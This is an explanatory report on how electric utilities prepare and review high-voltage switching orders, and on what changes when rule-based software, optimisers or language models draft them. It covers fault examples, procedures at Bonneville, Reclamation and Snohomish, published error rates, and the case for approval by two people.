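# Two-person review of AI-generated switching orders in electric utilities: reasons, failure modes and evidence

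## What a switching order is and who checks it

A switching order is the written, numbered sequence of operations that takes high-voltage equipment out of service or returns it to service. Utilities write one when a crew has to work on a line, a transformer or a switch that normally carries power. Some call it a switching program, sheet or procedure. A wrong step can kill a worker or cut off customers, so some utilities require a second person to approve the order before switching begins. Software, including language models, can now draft these orders, and a utility that uses it has to decide who should approve the draft and how much protection that approval provides.

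The dispatcher works in a control room, has authority over switching, and issues or approves the order. The field operator is the qualified person at the substation or on the line who carries out the steps. The preparer is whoever writes the order, which can be the dispatcher or the field operator, depending on the utility.

### What the equipment does

A breaker is a switch that can interrupt current, including the very large current of a short circuit. When contacts part while carrying current, the current tends to keep flowing through an arc between them, a column of hot conducting gas. A breaker puts the arc out inside a closed chamber of oil or insulating gas. The chamber hides the contacts, so a person beside the breaker has to rely on an indicator or a meter to tell whether it is open.

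A disconnect has blades that swing apart in the open air. Crews rely on it for isolation because they can see the gap, but a plain disconnect has almost nothing to put out an arc. Snohomish County PUD's *Transmission Switching Procedures (115kV)*, the rules of a public utility in Washington State, allows the simplest type of 115-kilovolt disconnect to break only the small current that magnetises one unloaded transformer, or the charging current of up to two miles of unloaded line. A breaker may interrupt any load up to its rating. The utility also owns sturdier switches, some of which can break load, so a preparer has to know which type is installed at each location.

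Grounds are cables or switches that connect a conductor to earth. If somebody energises the line by mistake, the grounds give the current a path other than a worker's body. They also drain off the voltage that a live line can induce in a dead one beside it. Locks physically prevent anyone from closing an open disconnect, and tags discourage it by showing that somebody is at work.

A clearance is the formal assurance to a crew that the equipment is isolated and will stay so. Bonneville Power Administration is a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest. Under its *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2024), a dispatcher who issues a clearance vouches for three things: isolating devices separate the equipment from the grid; those devices are open, tagged and, where the design allows, inoperable; and nobody will receive an order to close them until the crew's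 clearance holder returns the clearance.

### A worked example: Line 1 comes out for repair

Suppose two parallel lines, Line 1 and Line 2, connect the Alder and Birch substations. Each line has a breaker and a disconnect at each end. Line 1 has breaker 101 and disconnect 103 at Alder, and breaker 111 and disconnect 113 at Birch. The matching devices on Line 2 are 201, 203, 211 and 213. A crew needs to replace damaged insulators on Line 1. The essential steps of the order are as follows.

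| Step | Operation | Who | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that Line 2 and any other parallel paths can carry Line 1's load | Dispatcher | Avoids an overload when Line 1 opens |
| 2 | Open breakers 101 and 111 | Dispatcher, by remote control | Interrupts the current and removes both sources |
| 3 | Verify that 101 and 111 are open | Field operators and dispatcher | Makes it safe to move the disconnects |
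| 4 | Open disconnects 103 and 113 | Field operators | Makes a visible gap at each end |
| 5 | Lock and tag 103 and 113 | Field operators | Keeps the gaps open |
| 6 | Test Line 1 for voltage | Crew | Reveals a live source that the order missed |
| 7 | Apply grounds | Crew | Protects against a source that appears later |
| 8 | Issue the clearance | Dispatcher | Hands the line over for work |

A real order has more steps than this example. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a guide from the US workplace-safety regulator, has the system operator also disable and tag automatic devices such as reclosers, which would otherwise close a circuit again after a fault. Utilities also differ in the order of the last three steps. At Bonneville and Snohomish, the dispatcher issues the clearance first, and its holder then has the line tested and grounded before anyone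 works on it. The example puts the clearance last to mark when work may start.

Step 1 is there because the power on Line 1 shifts to the remaining paths the instant the line opens. The blackout of 8 September 2011 in the American Southwest began when a single 500-kilovolt line in Arizona faulted and tripped during maintenance work. According to Mirheydar's *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout* (2012), the redistributed power raised flows on the lower-voltage systems beneath it, voltages sagged and equipment overloaded. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, reports in *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* that about 2.7 million customers lost power, some for up to 12 hours.

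The loss of that line was unplanned. Forty-four minutes earlier, a neighbouring utility's monitoring software had shown that losing one of its transformers would overload a second one enough to trip it. The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012) found that the neighbour's operator was not watching that display. The load check in step 1 therefore has to cover more than the two lines on the drawing, and sometimes has to extend beyond the utility's own territory.

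What the switches can do determines the rest of the sequence. Opening 101 alone would stop the load on Line 1 but leave the line live from Birch, so both breakers have to open. They open before the disconnects because only they can put out the arc. Someone checks that they have opened because a breaker can fail to open fully while a control-room screen shows it open. The voltage test comes before the grounds because clamping a ground onto a live conductor creates a short circuit within a few metres of the person holding the clamp.

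### Four faulty versions

**(a) A disconnect is opened before its breaker.** The order has the field operator open 103 while 101 is still closed. The blades separate while carrying the full current of Line 1, and an arc forms between them. Line 2 keeps the voltages on either side of the gap similar, so the arc is milder than it would be on a lone line, but Snohomish allows only its better switches to break even this kind of loop current. The arc can stretch and drift until it touches a neighbouring phase or the steel frame, causing a short circuit. This produces molten metal and intense heat close to the operator, and the protective relays trip whatever feeds the short circuit.

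**(b) A disconnect on the parallel line.** Step 4 lists 203 instead of 103. The field operator therefore opens a plain disconnect on Line 2, which is the most heavily loaded line in the yard because it is now also carrying Line 1's load. This would likely cause an arc, take Line 2 out of service, and leave no path between Alder and Birch. If the arc goes out and the work continues, the crew is in danger because the lock and tag are on 203 while 103 is still closed. Only the hidden contacts of breaker 101 then separate Line 1 from the live equipment at Alder. The line will pass the voltage test in step 6 because it is dead at that moment, but one remote command to close 101 would make it live again.

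**(c) A generator missing from the network model.** The network model is the utility's computer record of equipment, connections and switch positions. Suppose a factory supplied from the middle of Line 1 has a generator that is not in the model. Every step of the order is correct according to the model, but the line is still not isolated. A generator running at a few hundred volts can feed power backwards through the factory's transformer, which raises the voltage to that of the line. Engineers call this backfeed. The voltage test detects it if the generator is running at the time, but if the generator starts later, only the grounds protect the crew.

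Where backfeed from customer generation or the low-voltage side is possible, federal construction rules require crews either to follow the rules for live work or to properly de-energise and ground the line (J. J. Keller, *1926.967 Special conditions*). Bonneville has the low-voltage switches on such sources opened and tagged for the clearance holder. Both rules depend on somebody knowing that the source exists. Snohomish County PUD is more cautious with customers' own high-voltage systems. Its *Switching and Clearance Procedures* (2024) forbids the dispatcher to issue switching orders for any that are not identified, and the crew must identify, isolate, test and ground the equipment itself.

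**(d) Grounds left on when the line returns to service.** After the repair, the disconnects are closed and the dispatcher closes breaker 101 while grounding cables still connect the line to earth. This creates a short circuit. Current many times the normal load flows through the cables, voltage dips across the area, and the relays open the breaker again within a fraction of a second. The cables can whip or burn, and anyone near them can be hurt. The fault also stresses the breaker and the transformers behind it, which shortens their lives.

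### From request to return to service

An order passes through several hands, and each of them checks something different.

A switching order starts with a request. Under federal rules, as published by FindLaw, the employee in charge of the clearance asks the system operator to de-energise a particular section of line. Snohomish asks for 48 hours' notice for an ordinary clearance and at least fifteen business days for transmission work that affects the wider interconnected grid. This gives the dispatcher time to study the outage before anyone writes the switching steps.

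At the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams and hydroelectric plants in the western states, the first check comes at this stage. The bureau's manual, *Hazardous Energy Control Program* (Summers, Arend and colleagues, 2019), requires the person who will lead the job to confirm from drawings and technical papers that the proposed isolation will work. An Operations Supervisor, the bureau's nearest equivalent of a dispatcher, must then verify this from the same kinds of documents.

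Who drafts the order varies. At Bonneville, the field operator, called a switchman, drafts it. Before asking for approval, the switchman inspects the equipment on site, checks which relays and automatic protection schemes the switching will affect, and walks through the sequence on a diagram or on foot in the yard. Nobody may erase anything on the form or insert lines between others, and nobody may change the order once the dispatcher has approved it.

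At Reclamation, the Operations Supervisor drafts the switching order on a Switching Program Form, with one operation per step. Old forms may be used only for reference, so every job needs a new one. At Snohomish, the dispatcher drafts the order.

The three utilities differ most clearly in how they review switching orders. At Bonneville, the field operator writes the order and the dispatcher approves it. The dispatcher can have a line struck out or the whole order voided and rewritten. This means two people consider the order with different information, since the field operator has seen the equipment and the dispatcher can see the state of the grid around it. However, the procedure lets the dispatcher decide how thorough the approval is. The dispatcher "may require" the order to be read aloud, but need not repeat it back in detail.

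Reclamation is stricter about signatures. The form is not valid until its preparer and a second checker have both signed and dated it, and for a clearance the second checker must be another Operations Supervisor. Another qualified person must check and initial any later correction by the preparer. Summers and colleagues do not tell the second supervisor how to check. The second supervisor checks the prepared form, which is less than an independent check, where the second person reaches a result without seeing or relying on the first person's. Two supervisors with the same training and drawings could both miss the generator in fault (c).

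Snohomish's standard clearance steps do not include a second approver. The dispatcher prepares the order, performs the final check and directs its execution. The field operator provides a second check only once switching has begun. In all three procedures a person prepares the order, and at Bonneville and Reclamation that person is one of the two who have thought it through. If software writes the draft and a utility keeps the same signature boxes, the order may be reviewed by only one person who has thought it through.

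Next the dispatcher issues the order, usually by radio or telephone, and the listener reads it back. Snohomish County PUD requires a word-for-word read-back on a recorded channel. Reclamation uses what the industry calls three-part communication for configuration changes that an Operations Supervisor directs. One person gives the instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms the repetition or starts again. For a clearance, Bonneville Power Administration requires the holder to repeat their own name, the exact name of the line, the type and number of the clearance, and the position of the ground switches. A read-back catches a misheard instruction but not one that was wrong to begin with, because a field operator who hears a mistaken "open 203" and repeats "open 203" has read it back correctly.

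During execution the field operator checks their own work. Summers and colleagues set out six basic steps for every operation:

1. Carry the form while switching.
2. Touch or point to the nameplate on the device to verify that it is the right one.
3. Recheck the form for the device and the sequence.
4. Verify that the device is in the position the form leads one to expect.
5. Perform the operation.
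6. Verify that the device has reached the desired position.

At disconnect 103, the field operator would put a finger on the plate reading 103, look back at the form, check that the blades are closed, open them, and look at all three phases to confirm that they are open. This routine breaks the habit of walking to the usual switch and turning the usual handle. The field operator must also stop and call the Operations Supervisor if an instruction is unclear or seems wrong, equipment does something unexpected, a device is in the wrong position, or the next step could create a danger. Bonneville has a similar rule and also requires field operators to review a colleague's order and initial it after the last line before carrying it out.

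Like the read-back, the self-check is weak when the order itself is wrong. In fault (b), the number 203 is on both the form and the plate, and the switch is closed as expected. A field operator might still catch the error if they know the yard well enough to ask why an order for Line 1 has led to a switch on Line 2.

Reclamation adds a check between the switching and the work. The Job Supervisor, who will hold the clearance, verifies the position of every isolating device, inspects every lock and tag, and has the equipment tested. The keys to the locks go into a lockbox, and each worker puts a personal padlock on the box, so nobody can reach the keys until the last worker has removed their padlock. Tags on control-room screens are for information only, and the manual forbids anyone to rely on them to protect people.

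Returning the line to service reverses the sequence. The crew removes the grounds, the holder releases the clearance, the field operators take off the locks and tags and close the disconnects, and the breakers close last. The dispatcher cannot see the grounds from the control room, so guarding against fault (d) depends largely on what workers report and record. At Bonneville, the clearance holder walks through the substation with a crew member before releasing the clearance. The holder then tells the dispatcher that the workers are clear and the portable grounds are off, and the dispatcher repeats this back. Reclamation has the crew record each ground's identification number, where it was first placed, who placed it and who removed it. It also requires a separate form for the return switching, with its own signature from a second supervisor.

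Much of this process can be skipped in an emergency. A Bonneville field operator may de-energise equipment on their own judgement when life or property is in danger, and may switch without doing the usual inspection first. Reclamation's managers may suspend the whole program to the extent an emergency requires.

### Reviewing the order and watching the switching

Two-person review of an AI-written switching order means that two qualified people approve the order before anyone carries it out. It is easy to confuse with another safeguard, in which a second person goes into the yard to watch the first one work, because both involve two people. Reviewers can find mistakes in the written order, such as a wrong device number. The person watching in the yard can stop the field operator from using the wrong handle or notice that the operator has missed a line of the order.

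The 2011 blackout began with a mistake of the second sort. Arizona Public Service had sent a technician to isolate a bank of capacitors on the 500-kilovolt line at its North Gila substation. The technician had switched capacitor banks about a dozen times before. The utility had a written order for this bank, the technician and the control-room operator confirmed that they had the same one, and the operator read steps 6 through 16 aloud. FERC and NERC found that the technician then skipped a critical step. A second signature on the order would not have prevented that mistake.

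For a clearance, Reclamation's manual calls for two signatures on the form but lists no observer during the switching. The field operator initials each step alone, and the Job Supervisor inspects the result afterwards. On smaller jobs that need no clearance, workers isolate equipment with their own padlocks, and the manual requires another authorised employee to check the placing and removal of every lock at the equipment.

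## How AI systems draft switching orders

Whoever drafts a switching order must choose the grid's end state and then list the operations that reach it safely. For the repair of Line 1, the end state is obvious because the crew needs the line open at both ends and grounded, so most of the work is putting the operations in the right order. For a dispatcher who wants to relieve an overloaded line, the hard part is choosing which line to open, since there may be hundreds of candidates. Opening the breakers on the chosen line is routine. Most published AI research concerns the choice of end state. Much less of it concerns the sequence, where a preparer can make mistakes such as listing a disconnect before its breaker.

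Software can draft by applying rules, by optimisation or with a language model.

| Method | Inputs | Output | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and templates | Network model, present switch positions, the utility's switching rules | A full list of steps | The steps follow the rules, for the equipment as the model records it |
| Optimisation | Network model, expected load and generation, equipment limits | A set of lines or switches to open | Calculated loadings for the plan; an exact solver can also prove that its model contains no better plan |
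| Language model | A written request or a summary of the grid, sometimes with manuals and past orders | Text, which may be steps or a list of lines | Nothing about the physics, unless other software checks the text |

### Rules applied to the network model

Suppose a dispatcher asks a rule-based program to take Line 1 out for repair. The program searches the network model for every device that joins Line 1 to the rest of the grid, and finds breakers 101 and 111 and disconnect switches 103 and 113. It then fills these device numbers into the utility's template for line work, which puts breakers before disconnect switches and the voltage test before the grounds. The same model and request always produce the same switching order, and an engineer can trace each step to the rule behind it.

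A correct template rules out fault (a), opening the disconnect under load. The method also avoids fault (b), the disconnect on the wrong line, as long as the model attaches disconnect 103 to Line 1. It cannot help with fault (c), the generator missing from the model.

Commercial software for distribution grids, the lower-voltage networks that serve most customers, already produces orders from a network model. Energy Central's *Can AI Replace ADMS in the Ops Center?*, a practitioner's post, describes a module that uses the grid's current operating state, along with readings from line sensors and selected customer meters, to generate switching orders that move load from one feeder to another. The module also checks whether protective relays need new settings before the switching starts, a step that a preparer focused only on switches could leave out. The post calls these orders "optimized",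 so such products combine rules with the next method.

### Optimisation

Power divides among all available paths, so disconnecting one line can draw power away from another that is overloaded. The survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) traces this use of switching to two papers from 1980. Choosing what to switch is difficult because a large grid has tens of thousands of switches, and no computer can try every arrangement of them.

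*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes an optimiser from Elia Group, which owns transmission operators in Belgium and Germany. The optimiser searches for ways to relieve overloads by disconnecting lines or splitting a substation's busbars, the heavy conductors to which its lines connect.

The program begins by listing the possible actions at each substation. It drops any action that would cut off part of the grid, either at once or after one further failure, and any that the real breakers and disconnects cannot produce. A genetic algorithm then combines the remaining actions at random, scores the combinations, and varies the better ones, at a rate of tens of thousands of combinations per second. One of its main scores is the total overload across all lines:

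overload = sum over all lines of max(0, worst-case flow − limit)

The worst-case flow on a line is its flow after whichever single failure loads it most. For speed, the search uses a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage problems. The program then recalculates a selection of the best plans with a full AC power flow, which includes voltages, before anyone sees them. Loading the grid data, searching and recalculating together take under 15 minutes.

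A plan produced this way may still leave lines overloaded. Westerbeck and colleagues accept this because planners can remove the overloads later by paying power plants to change their output. The program also doesn't calculate short-circuit currents or dynamic stability (whether the grid settles after a disturbance), because doing so would take too long. Operators have to run those studies themselves if they think a plan needs them.

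The optimiser outputs a target arrangement of the grid, including the number of connections that have to move from one busbar to another. Somebody still has to turn that arrangement into a safe sequence of operations, in which each disconnect moves only when it has no load to break.

### Language models

A language model produces text one fragment at a time, choosing each according to what came before. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing in this process enforces the laws of electricity or the limits of equipment, and that a wrong number looks exactly like a right one. They propose letting the language model interpret the request and call established engineering software, which does the calculations and checks them.

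Language models are attractive for this work because an operator can make requests in ordinary words. *Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (2025), a review, gives a hypothetical example in which an operator types "Prioritize power flow to the hospital district during the storm" and the model translates this into control commands. The review presents the idea as a proposal and gives no error rates.

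### A language model trained for wildfire shutoffs

The most detailed test of a language model that chooses switching actions appears in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, February 2026). The paper studies what happens when a utility shuts off lines in dangerous weather to keep them from starting a fire. The remaining lines have to carry more power, and the operator may have to cut off additional customers to avoid overloading them. Opening a few more lines can sometimes reduce those cuts. The model had to name up to three lines to open or recommend doing nothing.

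It learned from a conventional optimiser. For each shutoff, the optimiser chooses generator outputs, customer cuts and extra lines to open, so as to minimise

total cost = sum of (price × output) over generators + γ × (total demand cut off)

where γ is a penalty for each megawatt of demand that goes unserved. The solution has to balance supply and demand at every point of the grid, keep every line within its rating, leave the shut-off lines open and open no more than three others. Finding the best answer can take too long in an emergency, which is why Chehade and Zhu wanted a model that had learned the answers in advance. The optimiser uses the DC simplification, so a plan that it considers best can still produce poor voltages.

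The method has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** Chehade and Zhu simulated 200 shutoffs, kept some back for testing, and fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on the optimiser's answers to the rest. The model received a text summary of each shutoff and learned to reply in a fixed format, such as "open (S6:135)" for line 135 in corridor S6.
2. **Preference training.** The model proposed several plans for the same shutoff, and an AC power flow scored each by how far voltages strayed from their normal values. The researchers then trained the model on 440 pairs of plans to favour the one with better voltages.
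3. **Selection.** When in use, the model can produce several plans for one shutoff. Software discards the invalid ones and keeps the best of the others. If none is valid, it falls back on a safe default such as doing nothing.

A plan is valid in this sense if software can read it, it opens only lines that are still available, and it stays within the limit of three. These checks catch a plan that tries to open a line already out of service, but not one that chooses badly among the available lines.

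The test grid was the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard research model with 118 junctions, 186 lines and 54 generators. Before fine-tuning, the AC power flow calculation found no solution for half of the scenarios under the language model's plans, which often means the grid could not settle into a steady state. Fine-tuning brought the failure rate down to single digits. A small conventional neural network trained on the same examples failed least often, but occasionally chose much costlier plans.

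Preference training also improved typical voltages, but every method still produced some plans with poor voltages. The voltage comparison covers only the shutoffs for which all three trained methods produced a solvable case, so it leaves out the worst plans. Chehade and Zhu give no separate rate for invalid plans, and their published comparison does not include the selection stage.

The summaries the model reads list the lines and their status but leave out the numerical data. The model must therefore learn during training how this particular grid behaves, and a utility would need to retrain it on its own network, probably more than once as the network changed.

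For switching orders, the larger gap is that the model's output doesn't give a switching sequence. Chehade and Zhu sorted the lines in each training answer by name, so the order of the model's list doesn't show which line to open first. Their grid model also treats each line as a single element that is either open or closed, with no separate breakers and disconnects. A plan could pass every test in the paper and still lead to fault (a) when somebody writes out the steps. The single-digit failure rate covers only the choice of lines, in fewer than 200 test cases on one test grid, so utilities cannot use it as an error rate for drafted orders.

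### Other error rates from 2026

Results on related tasks give a rough idea of how well language models work with grid software. Rojas and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can run other programs and react to the results, to repair simulated grids that exceeded their limits after losing a piece of equipment. The agent fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and would have left the other 22 to an engineer. It reduced the total number of limit violations by 52.3%.

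In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) tested 14 language models on writing programs for grid studies. Many first attempts failed because a model invented a function or misused a real one. Supplying the relevant documentation and allowing up to three rounds of repair raised accuracy by 32 to 56 percentage points for all but the smallest models. Engineers then reviewed a set of programs that had produced the right number and confirmed that the program had carried out the requested analysis in 88% of cases with the full method, compared with 66% with simple repair alone. A drafted switching order could similarly leave every switch in the correct final position but follow a sequence that no dispatcher would have approved.

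Researchers have also used language models for reconfiguration of distribution grids, which means changing the open points between feeders to restore supply or spread the load. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, but consider that the feasibility of such plans should be evaluated separately. They work at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, one of China's two main grid companies, and argue that research agents should not make grid operating decisions.

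### What control rooms use today

Utilities have mostly adopted AI for tasks adjacent to switching. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use it to forecast demand and to decide which maintenance should come first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. That would be a serious problem for switching orders, since an investigator who finds a wrong step after an accident needs to know where it came from.

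GridOptions is an optimisation tool in use at a European transmission operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in such a control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans for avoiding overloaded lines, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out. The tool proposes switching actions but, as far as its published descriptions go, does not write the switching order. The paper adds that the tool still needs measures of its own uncertainty and reliability. Elia's optimiser has a similar purpose but is at an earlier stage, and planners at two European operators are evaluating it.

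**Genie** is a language-model system at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's transmission grid. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, introduced it as a pilot that would look for anomalies in requests to take equipment out of service, answer questions about procedures and suggest next steps, while operators kept the final decision. Genie therefore works at the request stage, before anyone writes the switching steps, and does not draft switching orders.

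Genie has since gone into daily use. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, a senior vice-president of the vendor, OATI, reports that the operator receives more than 700 new outage requests a day and that reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, Genie goes through more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. Khuhro reports the time saved but not how many faulty requests the system misses.

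**eGridGPT** is a research project at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original concept, in which a language model suggests actions, a simulation of the grid tests them, and a human operator makes the final decision. The paper reports a trial of only one task, matching equipment names between a control room's network model and the planners' model. The software did this within minutes, while staff usually need weeks. Reliable matching would help any program that drafts switching orders, because a draft depends on correct names and connections in the network model. By December 2025, *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) listed the system's uses as sorting alarms, automating outage studies and linking separate tools. Neither document describes the system writing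 switching orders.

Other products also support work closely related to switching but do not draft switching orders. EPRI (2026), the US industry's research institute, offers a language-model tool that sorts and explains alarms. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an assistant from the company Enline that runs a utility's existing analysis tools and briefs its operators. EPRI, the software firm Datch and a large utility have also tested a program that listens while a dispatcher and a field operator talk. DISTRIBUTECH's *How a utility can use AI to identify operator-to-field-operator miscommunications* explains that the program alerts both of them when their words do not match. It automates part of the read-back and, like the read-back, does not catch errors in the order itself.

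The closest thing to AI drafting in regular service is in Shenzhen, where China Southern Power Grid's local bureau has run a language model named Lingxi since September 2025. *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) on Lingxi's first year, reports that the system both generates and reviews operation tickets, the Chinese utilities' term for switching orders. The only figure it gives for the tickets is review time, which fell from about 30 minutes per ticket for a dispatcher to between ten and twenty seconds for Lingxi. The article does not explain how Lingxi drafts a ticket, how many errors it makes or misses, or whether a dispatcher still reads each ticket afterwards, so the faster review is not evidence that the tickets are safer.

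Elsewhere in China, Zhu Jizhong of the South China University of Technology leads a project on language-model agents for dispatching and emphasizes introducing them gradually. In *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026), he says the agents are meant to assist dispatchers, not replace them. His team would start with separate agents for demanding tasks such as forecasting and accident analysis, and would restrict every output to a set of safe actions.

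No North American or European utility appears to have announced that it uses a language model to draft switching orders. Security rules are one possible reason. Kroposki said in a talk that the North American rules for protecting critical grid systems currently allowed no cloud services, which would exclude the leading commercial models from the control room unless a utility could run them on its own computers. Khuhro is more optimistic and cites demonstrated ways to build compliant cloud applications. The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that utilities aren't using AI drafts, since some may be testing them privately.

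### From preparer to reader

A person who derives a switching sequence has to work out each step. To write step 4 of the example, the preparer follows Line 1 to Alder on the diagram, finds the disconnect and writes down 103. A person who receives a finished draft starts from the number on the page. If the draft has 203 instead, the reader can check the diagram to see which line 203 belongs to, but nothing in the task requires it.

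The possible arrangements therefore differ in who does the original thinking, even where the number of signatures stays the same:

| Arrangement | Who works out the sequence | Who reads it before switching |
|---|---|---|
| Reclamation's procedure for clearances | One supervisor | A second supervisor |
| Software drafts and two people approve | Software | Two people |
| Software takes the preparer's place | Software | One person |
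| A person drafts and software reviews | One person | Software |

A utility could describe the second or the third arrangement as two-person review. In the second, two people read and approve the order, but neither wrote it. In the third, the utility counts the software as one of the two, so only one person checks the draft before it is carried out. Shenzhen's figures raise the possibility of the fourth, in which the software takes over the second reader's work.

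The effect depends on the utility's current procedure. Snohomish's standard clearance steps have no second approver, so if software drafted the orders there, no person would have worked out the sequence independently. Bonneville could lose the field operator's inspection before drafting, which can reveal that a switch in the yard differs from the one in the records. A program that drafts from the network model does not inspect the yard, so the utility would have to keep the inspection as a separate duty. The field operator would then be comparing the yard with an order they had not written.

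Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Choi and colleagues keep a human in the final decision partly because eGridGPT is not legally accountable. Whoever signs a form like Reclamation's as the preparer of a software draft takes responsibility for a sequence they did not derive.

Planners may also have little time to read the plan. German planners usually spend about 45 minutes looking for switching plans by hand, and Belgian planners aim to finish in under 30. Westerbeck and colleagues allow their optimiser 15 minutes of that, which leaves roughly 30 minutes in Germany and less than 15 in Belgium. In that time, the planners have to understand a plan they did not devise and also carry out any stability and short-circuit studies the software did not run.

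The operator's task depends on how the software presents its proposals. GridOptions shows several plans side by side, so the operator has to compare them and choose. A mock-up in Kroposki's slides shows an assistant that reports a problem, proposes an action such as changing generator output, and ends with "Y/N" for the operator to accept or reject it.

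## The case for approval by two people

An operator who answers a yes-or-no prompt can approve a faulty switching order alone. A second approval reduces that risk but takes time on every order, including the correct ones. There are four arguments for requiring it anyway. Some switching errors are irreversible, and a second qualified person may know something the first does not. Two names on an order establish who is responsible for it, and the AI software that drafts an order has no licence or liability. The last two arguments are weaker because they only require somebody to answer for the order, which one person can do.

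### Irreversible errors

A faulty switching order can be rewritten in a few minutes if the error is found before switching begins, but the order has physical effects as soon as the field operator moves a handle. In fault (a), closing disconnect 103 again does not undo a burn. In fault (b), the crew may already be touching Line 1 when somebody closes breaker 101. Protective relays can stop a short circuit within a fraction of a second, but only after the current has started to flow.

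Other mistakes are easier to correct. A dispatcher who opens the wrong breaker by remote control and cuts off some customers can often close it again within minutes. Utilities already seem to require less approval when a mistake would be easy to reverse. *Switching Practices Survey* (Beare, 2000) asked North American utilities in 1998 and 1999 when they proceeded without a written and approved order. About 70% did so when adjusting transformer taps or voltage regulators, and 66% when switching capacitors by remote control, changes that operators can usually reverse. In emergencies, when waiting can do more harm than a mistake, 67% did so. The survey did not ask for reasons.

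A utility could therefore require a second approval only for orders that move disconnects or put people to work on equipment. Reclamation's procedure is already similar, requiring a second Operations Supervisor only when the order supports a clearance.

The units in Beare's survey handled an average of 3,488 switching requests a year. In Shenzhen, a dispatcher needed about 30 minutes to review one operation ticket before the language model took over that work. At that pace, a second reviewer would need roughly 1,740 hours a year to review 3,488 orders, which is close to a full-time job.

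| Errors per request | Errors a year at 3,488 requests | Review hours per error, if the second reviewer prevented every one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 500 |
| 0.0024 | 8.4 | 210 |
| 0.048 | 167 | 10 |

The rates in the first column are the highest in the survey's low-error group, followed by the lowest and highest in its high-error group. Preventing one error would take more hours than the table shows, because the survey also counts mistakes that field operators made while carrying out a correct order. A supporter of two approvals can argue that 500 hours is worth spending if the error would have killed somebody. An opponent can accept this and still ask whether the utility would save more lives by spending those hours on inspecting the yard or training field operators. This question can't be answered from the survey, because its error rates do not separate injuries from breaches of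 procedure that hurt nobody.

### What a second person can add

A second reviewer helps most when their knowledge differs from the first reviewer's. A line worker who has repaired the factory's supply may remember the generator in fault (c), while the dispatcher knows what else is out of service that day. A second dispatcher from the next desk would add less, because the two dispatchers' knowledge would overlap more.

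Hiring affects how much the two overlap. In the 1990s, control centres almost always chose people who had qualified in a field trade and had switched equipment for several years. Only 10 of the 159 operating units in the survey mentioned considering college education. A dispatcher with field experience can picture the yard while reading the order. But Beare noted that a shortage of candidates was forcing control centres to recruit people without that experience. A field operator's opinion of the order would be more useful to them.

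Many field operators received the order too late to give a considered opinion. Utilities' survey answers on how far ahead they sent it clustered at 20 to 24 hours and at zero, which meant that the dispatcher dictated the steps once the field operator had reached the site. A field operator copying down instructions at a substation has little chance to compare them with the drawings. Only 39% of units always required the field operator to go over the work with the dispatcher before starting, and 35% required them to walk through their part of the job first. Faster drafting could help if the utility used the time saved to send the order out a day earlier.

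The reviewer also needs to know what the order is for. Beare argued that background information lets field operators judge whether their instructions are correct and catch errors before acting. In fault (b), if the heading gives the purpose of the job as isolating Line 1, the field operator has a reason to question a step that opens 203. Most units (83%) included the purpose of the job, but only 40% listed the switch positions the field operator should expect to find. A utility that adopts AI drafting could require both in every draft.

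The expertise needed to review switching orders can fade. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes a European Parliament warning that people who trust AI over their own judgement miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. Today's dispatchers would judge AI drafts using what they learned by writing orders themselves, but their successors may never have written one. A utility that relies on a second expert reviewer would therefore have to keep giving people orders to write.

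### Who answers for the order

When an order carries a name, the field operator knows whom to call about a doubtful step, and an investigator knows whom to interview after an accident. The signer also has a personal reason to read carefully. In Beare's survey, 90% of units put the writer's name on the order and 72% put the approver's. At 55% of units, operators or their supervisors could face discipline for errors, although respondents at some of those units admitted that the policy was applied inconsistently.

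A program's name in the preparer's box does none of this, because nobody can interview the software about its intent or take away its qualification. The records may not help either, since the expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. Better logs would help the investigator, but somebody would still have to adopt the draft as their own.

Some utilities have accepted the need to keep a person accountable in other parts of their business. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, is introducing Google's AI tools for load forecasting and financial planning. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that Tami Wilson, the utility's finance chief, wants to automate routine work but leave accountability and risk management with human operators. She said that running short of power on an extreme day could cost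 up to $100,000 an hour. Switching errors can also kill people, so the case for human accountability is stronger there.

One person can be accountable for an order, so accountability alone doesn't justify requiring two. Supporters of two-person approval can point out that a lone approver has to both adopt the software's draft and judge it, with nobody else in a position to disagree. Reclamation's form separates these roles when people write the orders, because the preparer signs for working out the sequence and the checker signs for examining it. A utility could keep that separation by having one person rework the AI draft from the drawings and another check the result.

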